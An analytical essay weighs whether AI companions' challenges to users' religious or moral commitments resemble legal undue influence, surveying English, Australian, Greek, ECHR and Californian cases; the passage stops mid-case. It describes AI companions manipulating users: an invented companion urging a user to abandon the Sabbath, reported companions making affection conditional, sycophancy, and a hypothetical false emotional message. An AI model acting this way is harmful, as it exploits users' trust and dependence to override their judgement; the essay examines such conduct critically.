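# Undue influence as a model for moral persuasion by AI companions

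## What are AI companions, and what counts as challenging a user's deepest commitments?

Undue influence is a legal ground for setting aside a gift, contract or will because one person's influence displaced another's free and independent judgement. Judges apply it mostly to relationships of trust, such as those between a solicitor and a client or a carer and the person she looks after. An AI companion is an AI system that a user treats as a friend, partner or confidant. People talk to companions about their marriages, their fears and sometimes their faith. When a companion's reply gives a user reason to abandon a belief she has built her life around, the comparison with undue influence raises the question of whether her attachment makes that reply more objectionable than the same words from a program she feels nothing for.

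In an invented case, Miriam keeps the Sabbath, so from sunset on Friday until dark on Saturday she does not work, drive or touch her phone. Every night except Friday, she talks to an AI companion for about an hour. Over the months she has told it about her divorce, her quarrels with her sister and how long a Saturday afternoon can feel. One Thursday, during a conversation about a recipe, the companion writes, unprompted, "These rules are making you lonely. I think you should stop keeping them."

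Miriam uses an AI assistant at work to fix spreadsheet formulas. If the same two sentences appeared there, under a corrected column of figures, she would probably think the program had gone wrong. She might send a screenshot to a colleague and go back to the figures.

The companion and the spreadsheet assistant make the same remark, and it is equally true from either. Miriam has a sound reason to give the companion's more weight, as she would an old friend's over a stranger's, because only the companion has months of evidence about her Saturdays. It is more troubling that she would miss the companion if she lost it. She also cannot easily tell whether the remark serves her interests or those of the provider, the company that operates the system and profits from its use, especially since the Sabbath is the one day of the week she does not use it.

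*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of humanlike AI, suggests that advice from a system that a user sees as a trusted confidant "may carry greater affective weight" than the same content from an impersonal tool. A passage on products and ideologies goes further, claiming that a trusted companion has an influence that a plain tool could never have. This stronger claim assumes the truth of the first, which is a testable hypothesis.

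### Companions and tools

Researchers disagree about what makes a system a companion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks, defines companions as chatbots "designed to engage emotionally with users", often in an intimate social role. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) include any AI system that provides companionship for a human, whatever its designer intended, and require only that the bond appear mutual to the human.

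The definition by design doesn't easily cover a case that the same *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions, in which people accidentally form relationships with systems they started using for work. For *She's Like a Person but Better*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 204 heavy users of ChatGPT and of Replika, an app whose maker sells it as a companion, and interviewed 30. Some people used Replika as a writing assistant and some confided in ChatGPT, and the researchers concluded that companionship and assistance lie on a spectrum. Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, studied a Reddit forum with more than 75,000 members for people with romantic AI partners, and found that most of the partners discussed there run on ChatGPT. A user's relationship with a single product can also change over time. One participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026),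 a study of companion users, said that hers had gone from being "more like a tool to being more like a person".

For a question about influence, the user's relationship with the system is a better test than the product's label, because her attachment might change how a message affects her. "Companion" then describes a pairing of one user with one system, and a tool-like assistant is an AI system that someone uses for tasks and information without an emotional bond. Miriam's two programs could be the same product open in two windows. This definition is harder to apply than a label, which a regulator can check in a minute. A provider would have to infer from what its users write which of them have a companion, and that raises problems of its own.

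UK data suggest that the label "AI companion" would miss most companionship use if it covered only products made for that purpose. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 UK adults at the start of a month-long trial. In the previous year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which presents the same survey, 68% of the people who reported such use had used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, and 5% had used products made for companionship; respondents could name several products. Users of dedicated companions would then make up less than 2% of the whole sample.

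A later survey, *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026), gives a very different figure for dedicated products. In December 2025, 20.2% of its 2,002 adult respondents said they had ever used an AI companion, with Replika and Character.AI given as examples. Part of the gap arises because the question covered any past use, not just use in the past year. Of those users, 31% had tried a companion only once or twice, but excluding them still leaves about 14% of the sample. The number of people in Britain who use products sold as companions is therefore uncertain, perhaps because respondents, like researchers, understand the word "companion" in different ways.

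Both teams recruited through Prolific, an online panel of paid study participants, and both samples probably lean towards keen users of AI. In Enock and Margetts's sample, 93% had used a chatbot, compared with a 2026 figure of 58% from an Ipsos study for the BBC that they cite. Kirk and colleagues' respondents had also signed up for a month of studies involving conversations with AI. One third is therefore probably a high estimate for spring 2025, when Kirk and colleagues collected their data.

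It is harder to say how many of these conversations touch on religion or morals. Among people who use chatbots at least weekly, Enock and Margetts found that 31% sought personal or emotional support at least occasionally and 24.9% (about 17% of the whole sample) held "deep and meaningful conversations". Their examples of such conversations included religion and morality, but also politics and music. They did not ask who had raised the subject.

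### Emotional dependence

Many people have a companion without depending on it. People are emotionally dependent on a relationship when they rely on it for comfort or stability so much that losing it, or the other party's approval, would seriously hurt them. Hours of use are a poor measure of this. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, identifies dependence by what becomes secondary to use. One user described near-daily conversations "while giving up sleep, schoolwork, and contact with people". By that standard, if Miriam began cancelling dinners with her sister to talk to her companion, that would be better evidence of dependence than the fact that she uses it six nights a week.

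*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) examines cases where users came to harm. It associates dependence with four habits: treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, telling it vulnerable things about one's private life, trusting it, and deferring one's emotions to it. The cases suggest what to look for, but because they were chosen for the harm involved, they cannot show how common this combination of habits is or which habit leads to which.

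The words "or its approval" in the definition matter most for beliefs. Someone who would suffer from a companion's disapproval has a motive to agree with it whether or not it is right. Miriam might give up the Sabbath because she has thought about her Saturdays, or because she cannot bear another chilly conversation on Sunday. An observer might see the same result in both cases, but the companion has helped her to think only in the first.

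### Deep commitments and moral challenges

A deep commitment is a religious or moral conviction that a person treats as part of who she is and will not readily trade for other goods. One sign of such a commitment is that she refuses payment to act against it. Miriam, who keeps the Sabbath, would change her brand of coffee for a small discount, but she will refuse double pay for a Saturday shift and may resent the offer. Secular convictions can also be deep commitments, as they probably are for a vegetarian who eats no meat at her own brother's wedding or a pacifist who goes to prison rather than fight. Arguing strongly for a view is a weaker sign, since people also argue fiercely about matters such as football.

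Such commitments often connect a person to other people. Because she keeps the Sabbath, Miriam has a table to join on Friday night, a congregation on Saturday morning, and the long afternoon that follows. If she stopped on the companion's advice, she might lose more company than she gained and rely more on the companion.

A moral challenge is a statement or question that gives a user reason to doubt or abandon a deep commitment. The definition is deliberately broad. It includes true statements and mild questions ("Have you ever wondered who made these rules?"), and a challenge that meets it may or may not be wrong. People change their religion and their morals partly because others challenge them, and many are glad of it afterwards.

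Sometimes the user asks for the challenge. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), a study of what users write about such conversations, describes people who asked an AI system to evaluate and criticise religious doctrines and often treated its responses as a form of logical authority. One of them felt that the system "was confirming my conclusions" and noted how easily it could reinforce strong theological claims with no credible religious authority behind them. A user who asks for a challenge has some control over its subject and timing, but she may still not judge the answer independently.

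A challenge can also arrive uninvited, as Miriam's did. The best-known allegation of this kind comes from sworn testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025, published by Lima-Strong (2025) in *Transcript*. A Texas mother, "Jane Doe", said that a chatbot on Character.AI, a platform where users talk to invented characters, had turned her teenage son against the family's church by persuading him that there is no God and that Christians are hypocrites and sexists. Her son was a minor, and she is suing the company. She also described sexual exploitation and encouragement to self-harm, so we cannot tell from her account what effect the remarks about religion had on their own. She did not say whether he had raised the subject himself.

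A common and awkward case falls between these. Language models tend to be sycophantic, meaning that they agree with or flatter the user even when this makes them less accurate, and Kirk and colleagues found that steering a model to seek a relationship with the user made it more sycophantic. A companion may therefore echo a user's doubts more often than it opposes her convictions. Suppose Miriam has grumbled about Saturdays for weeks. The message telling her to stop may then be flattery that matches her mood on a Thursday evening but goes against a conviction she holds all week. She never asked whether she should stop, though the message drew mostly on her own complaints. An invitation can also lapse. A user who wanted arguments against her faith in March may not want them in June, after a funeral.

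### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion and undue influence

Persuasion means influencing someone by giving them reasons. For example, Miriam's companion might point out that she has described nine of the last ten Saturdays as lonely, and ask whether rules that leave her lonely are worth keeping. She can check the count, and even if she accepts it, she can still decide that the rules are worth keeping.

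Manipulation bypasses or exploits a person's judgement. Suppose an AI companion messages a user at two in the morning on the anniversary of her father's death, claiming that it "cried" all through last Saturday while she was away. The claim is false, and the message relies on her grief and tiredness, instead of an argument, to persuade her.

Coercion influences people by making the consequences of refusal unacceptable. "Give this up or I will never speak to you again" would be a clear case, provided that Miriam depends on the companion enough to dread its silence. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* reports that companions already apply milder pressure of this sort. Some said they needed their users and made their love conditional on the user's investment in the relationship, and one constantly asked a participant to reassure him of her love. Whether withdrawing affection can ever be harmful enough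 to count as coercion depends on the theory of coercion.

Undue influence is a legal term, and the standard examples involve property. For example, an elderly man relies on one carer for his meals, his medicine and nearly all his conversation, and he signs his house over to her without talking to anyone else. She has not threatened him and may not have lied to him, but a court may still set the gift aside if it concludes that her influence displaced his own judgement.

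That last possibility makes the legal idea interesting for Miriam's case. The message she received on Thursday contains no threat and no evident trick, and it hardly offers a reason. If something is wrong with it, the most likely source is the relationship in which she received it.

### The question in three parts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a concern that companions may influence people's beliefs "in ways that unduly limit independent decision-making", for example by creating emotional dependence. The phrase combines a claim about what companions do to people with a judgement that it is wrong. Calling the result coercive is a further claim, and each of the three needs a different kind of support.

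Researchers can test whether dependence increases influence by presenting the same challenge to people who have a bond with a system and people who do not, then measuring how much each group's views change. They would have to separate the effect of the bond from the effect of what the companion knows about the user, since only the bond raises the worry about dependence.

Measurement alone cannot settle whether a user's dependence makes an AI companion's influence wrongful. Friends influence us more than strangers do, and nobody proposes to forbid that. A therapist who urges a patient to leave her church may do wrong even if the patient ignores the advice. The law of undue influence and the rules of the professions are useful here because judges and professional bodies have had to say which uses of trust are improper, and why.

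A companion's challenge might abuse the user's trust or manipulate them without being coercive, so "coercive" may not describe what is wrong with it. The remedy depends on the kind of wrong. If the problem is a threat, the provider can remove it by making sure the companion's warmth never depends on what the user believes. But misplaced trust may be harder to address when the companion is unconditionally warm, and Miriam may then need to talk to someone outside the relationship before she decides.

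## What must be shown to prove undue influence?

English judges have been deciding for more than two centuries when one person's trust in another makes a gift or guarantee suspect. The leading modern authority is *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), in which the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, decided eight appeals together. In each case a wife had put up her interest in the family home as security for the debts of her husband or his company, and later claimed that he had unduly influenced her.

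Lord Nicholls, with whom the other four judges agreed, pointed out that people try to influence one another's decisions every day. Courts intervene when someone obtains consent by unacceptable means, so that it "ought not fairly to be treated as the expression of a person's free will". He thought undue influence could not be defined more exactly because people gain and use influence in too many ways.

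### Pressure and trust

A claimant can prove actual undue influence by showing that the other party applied improper pressure, such as an unlawful threat. Suppose a carer tells an elderly man that his medicine will stop unless he signs his house over to her. He could rely on the threat alone, even if he had hired her that week and never trusted her.

Often there is no such evidence because the two people were alone, and sometimes there was no pressure at all. Someone who trusts another person to look after her affairs may agree to whatever he proposes. The trusted person can then misuse his influence, as Lord Nicholls recognised, "without any specific overt acts of persuasion". The claimant may therefore ask the court to infer the misuse from two facts, which lawyers call presumed undue influence. She must prove that she placed trust and confidence in the other party, or that he had gained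 some ascendancy over her. She must also prove that the transaction "calls for explanation", because the relationship does not readily account for it. The court may then infer that he abused his influence unless he produces evidence to the contrary.

Even when undue influence is "presumed", the claimant has to prove her case over the trial as a whole. The presumption only settles who must produce evidence next. Lord Nicholls gave the example of *Bainbrigge v Browne* (1881), in which an impoverished father persuaded his inexperienced children to pledge their future inheritance as security for his mortgage debts. The children won, although the judge had no direct evidence of pressure. None of them was fully free of their father's control, none seemed to understand business, and the father never came to court to explain himself.

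Some lawyers would distinguish more sharply between pressure and trust. In *The Equitable Doctrine of Undue Influence*, a study of gifts made under religious influence, Ridge (2003) treats actual and presumed undue influence as two applications of the doctrine and hopes Australian courts will not follow the House of Lords in merging them. Lord Clyde, who sat in *Etridge*, by contrast thought that all these classifications added "mystery rather than illumination".

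### Relationships of influence

In some relationships the claimant doesn't have to prove that she trusted the other party. Lord Nicholls's examples were parent and child, guardian and ward, trustee and beneficiary, solicitor and client, and doctor and patient. Judges presume that the stronger party had influence, and he cannot argue otherwise. He can still argue that he did not abuse it, and the claimant must point to a transaction that calls for explanation.

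A relationship belongs on this list only if one party depends on the other and people in that kind of relationship do not normally make large gifts to the stronger party. Marriage is excluded because it does not meet the second condition. A wife may trust her husband completely, and judges recognise the opportunities this gives him, but they see nothing strange in her giving him money out of affection.

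The position of religious advisers is less clear. According to Ridge, courts have automatically presumed influence between confessor and penitent and between spiritual adviser and follower, though in modern cases they usually examine the particular relationship instead. Lord Nicholls did not name religious advisers in his examples, but he did not offer the examples as a complete list.

Friends are not on the list either, so someone who claims that a friend had influence over her must prove it from the facts. The trust need not concern money. The House of Lords accepted reliance, dependence and vulnerability as descriptions of the weaker party's position, and said that no single description covers every case. In *Quek v Beggs* (1990), an Australian case that Ridge recounts, a terminally ill woman gave most of her property to her Baptist pastor. She had cut herself off from her children and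 relied almost entirely on the pastor and his wife for company, practical help and prayer. On a generous reading of the facts, he sincerely believed, as she did, that God had asked her to make the gifts. She never changed her mind, but after her death her children sued and the court set the gifts aside.

In the older case of *Morley v Loughnan* (1893), according to the law report reproduced by uniset.ca, a man of no means took a job as travelling companion to a rich man with epilepsy. He converted his employer to the beliefs of the Exclusive Brethren, a strict Protestant sect. The employer left home and spent his last seven years in seclusion with the companion, consulting him on spiritual and worldly matters and letting him regulate his diet and medicine. He also placed nearly all his fortune in the companion's hands. After the employer died, his executors sued only for the money and won.

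Ordinary trust between family members may not be enough to prove undue influence. In *Thompson v Foy* (2009), a mother had transferred her home to her daughter, who was to borrow against it and pay her mother from the loan. The money did not arrive as promised, and the mother asked the High Court to undo the transfer. Mr Justice Lewison found no undue influence. A mother does not come under her daughter's influence merely by trusting her to keep a promise. The pastor's parishioner in *Quek* had far fewer other people to consult than the mother did.

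An AI companion resembles a friend more than a solicitor, so a court that applied these rules to Miriam would expect her to prove that she trusted it. Months of confiding in the companion about her divorce would help her case, but having her sister and her congregation to turn to would weaken it.

### A transaction that calls for explanation

Trust alone does not raise the presumption. If it did, every birthday present from a child to a parent would be suspect, and Lord Nicholls said that such a law would be "rightly open to ridicule". He adopted Lord Justice Lindley's test from *Allcard v Skinner* (1887). When a gift is small, the claimant needs some proof that the recipient actually used his influence. When it is too large for friendship, charity or other ordinary motives to explain, the recipient has to justify it. The greater the disadvantage to the vulnerable person, the better the recipient's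 explanation must be.

The test depends on what people in a given relationship ordinarily do. A wife who guarantees her husband's business debts takes a serious risk and gets nothing directly in return, and judges had struggled for years over whether this was "manifestly" to her disadvantage. Lord Nicholls dropped the phrase. He observed that a couple's fortunes usually rise and fall together and that wives often have good reasons to sign, so such a guarantee does not ordinarily call for explanation. An elderly man's gift of his house to his carer probably would call for one.

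A claimant can win without having lost anything, since disadvantage is not an essential element of undue influence. Without a disadvantage to point to, she has to prove the misuse of influence in some other way. In practice, people rarely sue over a harmless transaction.

### *Allcard v Skinner*

Miss Allcard was living with her mother in a London hotel when she told a clergyman that she wanted to go to confession, and he referred her to the Reverend Mr Nihill. In June 1868, according to a London correspondent for New Zealand's *Evening Star* (archived by Papers Past), Nihill introduced her to Miss Skinner, the Lady Superior of the Sisters of the Poor, an Anglican sisterhood. The next day Miss Allcard enrolled as an associate and began visiting the poor. She entered the convent as a postulant after a year and a half and became a full sister in August 1871. *Equitable Undue Influence and Religion*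 (Ridge, 2024) describes her as educated and in her mid-thirties.

She vowed poverty, chastity and obedience. The rules required her to regard the voice of the Superior as the voice of God, and to kneel when reproved and not defend herself. She also promised not to seek advice from outsiders without Miss Skinner's consent. The rule of poverty required her to give up everything she owned, but not necessarily to give it to the sisterhood. She transferred money and shares worth about £8,000, according to press reports, to Miss Skinner and made a will in her favour.

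Miss Allcard was soon unhappy. According to the *Evening Star* account in Papers Past, she once worked at the wash-tub from six in the morning until ten at night. Within a few months of becoming a sister she wanted to leave, but was told that she was there for life. She left in 1879 and became a Roman Catholic. The Spectator reported in February 1887 that her first Catholic director had talked her out of reclaiming the money. Another former sister later recovered her property, which seems to have encouraged Miss Allcard to try. She made her claim in March 1885 and sued that August.

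The trial judge, Mr Justice Kekewich, found against her. He thought that she had formed her intention before she came under the convent's exclusive influence, and that she had waited too long. The Court of Appeal also dismissed her claim, but it found an unrebutted presumption of undue influence, because Miss Allcard had submitted so completely to her Superior that she could not freely exercise her own will. All three appeal judges accepted that Nihill and Miss Skinner had behaved properly. They had spent most of the money on charitable works, with Miss Allcard taking part, and had kept nothing for themselves. The case is unusual among those on religious gifts, Ridge notes, because donor and recipient shared altruistic motives and no one gained personally, and it is one reason people still debate whether the doctrine requires a wrongdoer.

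Miss Allcard lost because of the delay. A gift made under undue influence is voidable rather than void, so it stands until the giver asks a court to undo it. She must ask within a reasonable time after the influence has ended. Miss Allcard waited about six years after leaving the convent. The Spectator's *Enthusiasm and Its Responsibilities* explained in 1887 that Lord Justice Lindley held she had virtually confirmed the gift by leaving it so long. He and Lord Justice Bowen would otherwise have let her recover at least some of her property. Lord Justice Cotton dissented and would have allowed part of her claim despite the delay.

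A reader soon wrote to the magazine that it had misunderstood the principle. His letter, printed in The Spectator as *Allcard v. Skinner*, argued that the court had distinguished "between persuasion and command, between enthusiasm and obedience". On this reading, the court would have upheld the gift if Miss Allcard had given away her fortune out of zeal alone, but it was suspect because she had bound herself to obey the person who received it. The reading fits her case well but not all the later ones. The pastor in *Quek* was a friend, and nothing in Ridge's account suggests that he gave orders.

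Lord Justice Lindley wrote that "of all influences religious influence is the most dangerous and the most powerful". Ridge pairs this remark with an 1807 argument by the barrister Sir Samuel Romilly, who told a court that a spiritual adviser can threaten eternal misery or promise eternal happiness, and that a parent or guardian has no comparable power. The judge in *Quek* added that an adviser can easily plant a suggestion about the will of God in a vulnerable believer. Lindley also said that courts had set such gifts aside without proof that anyone had used influence, because the circumstances made proof impossible.

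None of this rests on measurements of religious influence, and Romilly was arguing for a client. In the 1880s the Church of England was quarrelling over ritualism and whether it should have convents at all, so the judges may have shared a wider suspicion of convents like Miss Skinner's. Allen (2022), in *Law and Religion in the Commonwealth*, points out that reported cases of religious undue influence were uncommon before 1887. The judges therefore had few examples to generalise from.

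Romilly's argument does little to explain an AI companion's influence, because Miriam does not believe the companion can offer her heaven. The point about subtle suggestion applies better, since a companion can return to the same idea in dozens of friendly conversations. Influence may be easier to prove with a companion, because the provider may well have a record of every message its system sent, whereas no one kept a transcript of what Mr Nihill told Miss Allcard in confession.

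### Independent advice

The usual way to rebut the presumption is to show that the person took independent advice, meaning informed advice from someone outside the relationship. Miss Skinner could not do this because Miss Allcard had promised not to consult outsiders. Mr Justice Kekewich had said that Miss Allcard would have rejected any warning as "a temptation of the evil one". It made no difference that advice would probably have failed, because a rule against consulting outsiders is evidence of what a relationship is like, whatever they would have said.

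An adviser can also know too little to help. *Inche Noriah v Shaik Allie bin Omar*, reported in 1929, went from Singapore to the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for Britain's colonies. The judgment, whose opening appears in Supreme Today's *Inche Noriah binte Mohamed Tahir v Shaik Allie bin Omar* (1928), describes the claimant as a Malay woman "wholly illiterate and of great age". In April 1922 she signed a deed giving property to her late husband's nephew, who managed her affairs. The trial judge set the deed aside, but an appeal court reversed his decision by a majority. It found that no relationship raised the presumption of undue influence, and that there was enough evidence to rebut the presumption even if one had.

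The Privy Council restored the trial judge's result. One solicitor had drafted the deed, and another, who witnessed it, had made sure that she understood it and was signing freely. But as the case summary *Inche Noriah v Shaik Allie Bin Omar* explains, the second solicitor had not asked enough to discover that she was giving away almost everything she had. He also did not tell her that she could keep the property while she lived and leave it to her nephew by will. *Fiduciary Relationships*, a lawyer's account of the case, accepts that he acted in good faith, but his independence was not enough because he did not know how much she was giving away.

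Legal advice is not the only way to rebut the presumption, and good advice does not always succeed. In *Etridge* the House of Lords explained that a person may understand exactly what she is giving away and still act under someone's influence, so a court must ask whether the advice had an "emancipating effect" in her case. The adviser does not have to approve of her decision. Lord Nicholls quoted an earlier judge who said that competent adults decide for themselves and need only have an independent person explain the consequences clearly. An adviser should stop acting only in exceptional cases, when it is glaringly obvious that someone is grievously wronging the client.

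The House of Lords set a different standard for banks, which cannot see what happens inside a marriage. A bank that takes a wife's guarantee of her husband's debts can usually protect itself by getting her solicitor's written confirmation that he has advised her. The solicitor must meet her face to face, without her husband, explain what she could lose and tell her that the choice is hers. The solicitor may also act for her husband, because the judges thought that a separate one would often cost too much. Lord Nicholls acknowledged that some wives would still sign under undue influence. The procedure gives lenders reasonable confidence that they can enforce the guarantee, but the solicitor's confirmation is weak evidence that the wife was free of her husband's influence.

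In *Thorne v Kennedy* (2017), the High Court of Australia considered two agreements that a woman had signed against excellent legal advice. Ms Thorne, as the court called her, had met a wealthy property developer online and moved to Australia to marry him. Shortly before the wedding, he gave her an agreement that would leave her very little if they separated, and told her there would be no wedding unless she signed. An independent solicitor strongly warned her not to sign, but she did, and she signed a second, similar agreement after the wedding.

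All seven judges held that the agreements should be set aside, five of them partly on the ground of undue influence. The bride's family had already flown in for the wedding. She depended on her fiancé for her home and her prospects of staying in the country, was emotionally committed to the marriage, and hoped for a child. The majority inferred from these facts that she had felt unable to refuse, and did not presume influence from the engagement alone. The solicitor had told her what the document meant but could not change her circumstances. On this reasoning, rejecting clear and informed advice can be evidence that someone was not free, although people also reject good advice because they disagree with it.

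### Affection in California

California's legislature has put much of this into a checklist. Section 15610.70 of the state's Welfare and Institutions Code, part of its law on the abuse of elderly and dependent adults, defines undue influence as "excessive persuasion" that overcomes a person's free will and results in inequity. A court must consider four factors:

- the victim's vulnerability, including isolation, emotional distress and dependency, and whether the influencer knew or should have known of it;
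- the influencer's apparent authority, for example as a relative, carer, expert or spiritual adviser;
- the influencer's actions or tactics;
- the fairness of the result, including how far it departs from what the victim previously intended.

The tactics include controlling a person's contact with others, access to information or sleep. They also include the "use of affection, intimidation, or coercion". A carer could fall under this heading without making any threat, for example by becoming affectionate whenever the house is mentioned and cool when the subject is dropped.

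The section does not make affection improper in itself. The court weighs it with the other factors, and an unfair result alone does not prove undue influence. If it did, courts could set aside any generous gift to a kind nurse. But the checklist does direct a judge to consider warmth as something a person can use for a purpose. English judges have tended to consider this only indirectly, by asking about trust. In *Hall v Hall* (1868), an English case about a will, the judge told the jury that appeals to affection or gratitude were legitimate.

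### Wills and recent changes in the United Kingdom

In English law, anyone who challenges a will for undue influence must prove coercion, whereas undue influence can sometimes be presumed when the challenge is to a gift. Suppose the elderly man leaves his house to his carer in his will. His relatives must prove that she overbore his wishes, even though he was the only other witness and is now dead. If he had given her the house while he was alive, his dependence on her and the size of the gift might have required her to explain it.

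The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed narrowing this gap in May 2025. Its report, *Modernising Wills Law*, recommended allowing courts to infer undue influence when the evidence gives reasonable grounds to suspect it. The change would need an Act of Parliament, so the Commission attached a draft bill. If it became law, relatives would no longer need direct proof of what happened between the man and his carer.

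The following month, the Supreme Court changed the duties of lenders in *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank*. A couple had borrowed jointly, and part of the loan paid off the man's own debts. The court held that a lender must take the *Etridge* precautions whenever more than a trivial part of a joint loan pays one partner's debts. The decision did not change the elements of undue influence between the partners. *Undue Influence* (Hill, 2025), a barrister's survey of the case law, places it in the line of cases that includes *Etridge*.

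## Does the law protect a person's beliefs, or only their gifts and contracts?

If Miriam had given away her savings under undue influence, a court could order the money returned. But her AI companion asked her for nothing. If she takes its advice and stops keeping the Sabbath, a court has no deed to cancel or property to return, and it cannot order her to believe again.

This limit lets a court settle a dispute over a gift without deciding which religion is true or whose conversion was sincere, which is an advantage. In *Morley v Loughnan*, the judge could order the return of the money without deciding whether the rich convert had been right to join the Exclusive Brethren. But the limit also means that a spiritual adviser doesn't have to justify talking a dependent follower out of her religion, even though the adviser must justify a large gift from her.

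Greek criminal law, lawsuits against the Unification Church in California and the conversion statutes of several Indian states come closer to protecting belief itself.

### Proper and improper proselytism

Greece made proselytism a crime in 1938, under the dictatorship of Ioannis Metaxas. The statute, amended in 1939, punishes anyone who tries to undermine the beliefs of a person of another religion through inducements, fraud or "taking advantage of his inexperience, trust, need, low intellect or naïvety". Trust and need also matter in undue influence cases, but the Greek law imprisons the persuader rather than restoring property.

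Minos Kokkinakis, a Jehovah's Witness, had been arrested more than sixty times when he and his wife called on Mrs Kyriakaki in Crete in March 1986. They talked to her for ten or fifteen minutes about pacifism and scripture. Her husband, the cantor at a local Orthodox church, told the police. A Greek appeal court upheld Mr Kokkinakis's conviction, finding that he had exploited her inexperience and low intellect, although she testified that the discussion had not influenced her beliefs.

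In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights held by six votes to three that Kokkinakis's conviction violated his freedom of religion. The court said this freedom includes the right to try to convince one's neighbour, without which the freedom to change one's religion would probably be "a dead letter". It distinguished bearing witness from improper proselytism, which might involve offering material or social advantages, putting improper pressure on people in distress or need, or even using violence or brainwashing.

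The judges declined to define improper proselytism any further. A state could punish it, but the Greek courts had repeated the statute's words without explaining what Mr Kokkinakis had done wrong. On this approach, contradicting someone's religion is not improper in itself, so anyone who objected to the message Miriam received would have to point to something else, such as deception or pressure.

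### Officers, airmen and civilians

Five years later the same court considered whether a relationship could create that pressure. *Case of Larissis and Others v. Greece* (European Court of Human Rights, 1998) concerned three Pentecostal officers in one air force unit who had tried to convert junior airmen and civilians. Greek military courts convicted them of proselytising both groups, but suspended the penalties on condition that they did not reoffend within three years.

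One of the airmen, Antoniadis, served under one of the officers. About seven times, officers read the Bible aloud to him and encouraged him to accept Pentecostal beliefs. Whenever he came back from leave, his superior asked whether he had visited the Pentecostal Church. Antoniadis said he felt obliged to take part in these discussions because the men outranked him. Another airman, Kokkalis, was not under the direct command of any of the three officers, but one engaged him in theological discussion about thirty times and another about fifty. At first they hid that they were not Orthodox. He called them very good officers who were always polite to him, but said their approaches bothered him.

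Airman Kafkas gave a different account. He said he had approached his commanding officer on his own initiative to ask why the officer was so peaceful, and the officer said it came from reading the Gospel. Kafkas began to read the Bible and asked the officers for advice when he had questions. He denied that they had pressed him to convert. His father testified that they had exploited their rank and promised his son leave if he would visit their church. The first court heard only the father, because Kafkas's wife was ill on the day of the trial. The appeal court heard Kafkas and still upheld the convictions.

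The civilians included a family whose relative had begun raging at his wife and saying he saw Satan in her. One of the officers calmed him, then preached to the family and some neighbours. Two of the officers spent several months trying to convert Mrs Zounara, whose marriage had broken down after her husband joined the Pentecostal Church. They told her that she and her children were possessed by the devil. She developed psychological problems and eventually cut off all contact with the officers.

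The European Court of Human Rights let the convictions over the airmen stand, by large majorities, but held that those over the civilians violated the officers' religious freedom. It found no evidence that the officers had used threats or inducements on Antoniadis or Kokkalis, but reasoned that military rank can make it hard for a subordinate to rebuff a superior or "to withdraw from a conversation initiated by him". An exchange of ideas that a civilian could accept or reject may amount to harassment in a barracks. The judges added that not every discussion of religion between people of unequal rank is improper, but these officers had persisted, and their status had put the airmen under pressure "even if this pressure was not consciously applied".

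The judges found it decisive that the civilians were under no comparable constraint. Nothing suggested that the family had felt obliged to listen. Mrs Zounara was plainly distressed, but the judges were not persuaded that she needed special protection, and they took her eventual break with the Church as a sign that nobody had put improper pressure on her.

The messages in *Larissis* differed between listeners. The officers spoke to Kokkalis about eighty times and preached to the family once. But Mrs Zounara heard much harsher things than the airmen apparently did, and she seems to have been in a worse state. She and Kafkas had both sought the officers out. Yet Greece could punish the officers for what they said to him and not for what they said to her, mainly because they outranked him.

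Unlike the officers, Miriam's companion influences her through affection rather than authority, and she can close the app. If she dreads losing her main confidant too much to close it, her position is somewhat like the airmen's. If she can close it without that dread, she is more like Mrs Zounara, and neither her divorce nor her loneliness would make the challenge improper. The judgment also concerned only what Greece was allowed to punish. It did not require any state to punish officers who evangelise, and it left the airmen's beliefs alone.

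One of the judges, Pieter van Dijk, accepted the reasoning about rank but thought the officers should have been able to rebut what he called "the assumption of undue influence". Kafkas had said under oath that he acted freely. Van Dijk noted that the Greek appeal court seemed to doubt Kafkas's credibility, presumably because he had converted, but not that of his father, who had presumably disliked the conversion. His objection applies to any rule that protects beliefs from influence. If a court suspects that a convert was influenced, it may treat his own account of his faith as a product of that influence, so he cannot use it to show that he believes freely.

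### "Coercive persuasion" in California

American judges faced this problem when families tried to remove adult children from Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church. The families' experts spoke of "coercive persuasion", which most people called brainwashing. Drawing on studies of Korean War prisoners, they argued that a group could impair its members' judgement by controlling their social contact, sleep, food and information.

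*Katz v. Superior Court* (1977), a California Court of Appeal case, concerned five members of the Unification Church, all over 21, whose parents had persuaded a trial court to make them temporary conservators, with legal custody of their adult children. The parents wanted their children "deprogrammed", which meant holding them in one place and arguing them out of their faith. The parents' psychiatrist had interviewed each member for a little over an hour. He reported poor memory, blunted emotions and a child-like smile. A psychologist thought the members' drawings resembled those of prisoners of war.

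The members' psychiatrist replied that coercive persuasion was speculative without drugs, hypnosis, captivity or some greater fear, and that what the other experts had described usually accompanies religious devotion. One member pointed out that she had left the group, thought about it for four days and gone back.

The appeal court conceded that reasonable people could disagree about this evidence. It set the remaining orders aside because the statute was too vague to justify them and because they violated the members' religious freedom. It reasoned that a court could not decide whether faith or coercive persuasion had changed someone's life without questioning whether the faith was valid. By the time of the ruling, three of the five members had withdrawn from the case. When the first of them consented to a conservatorship, her lawyers reported that they could not find out whether she had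 done so freely. Anyone who suspected the Church of overpowering her judgement had reason to suspect the deprogrammers too.

Eleven years later, in *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988), the Supreme Court of California let two former members sue the Church. One was David Molko, a 27-year-old law graduate. In January 1979 two men approached him at a San Francisco bus stop and invited him to dinner. He asked whether they had a religious connection, and they said no. After dinner a van took him to a rural camp, where lectures, exercise and group discussion filled each day and a member of the group went everywhere with him.

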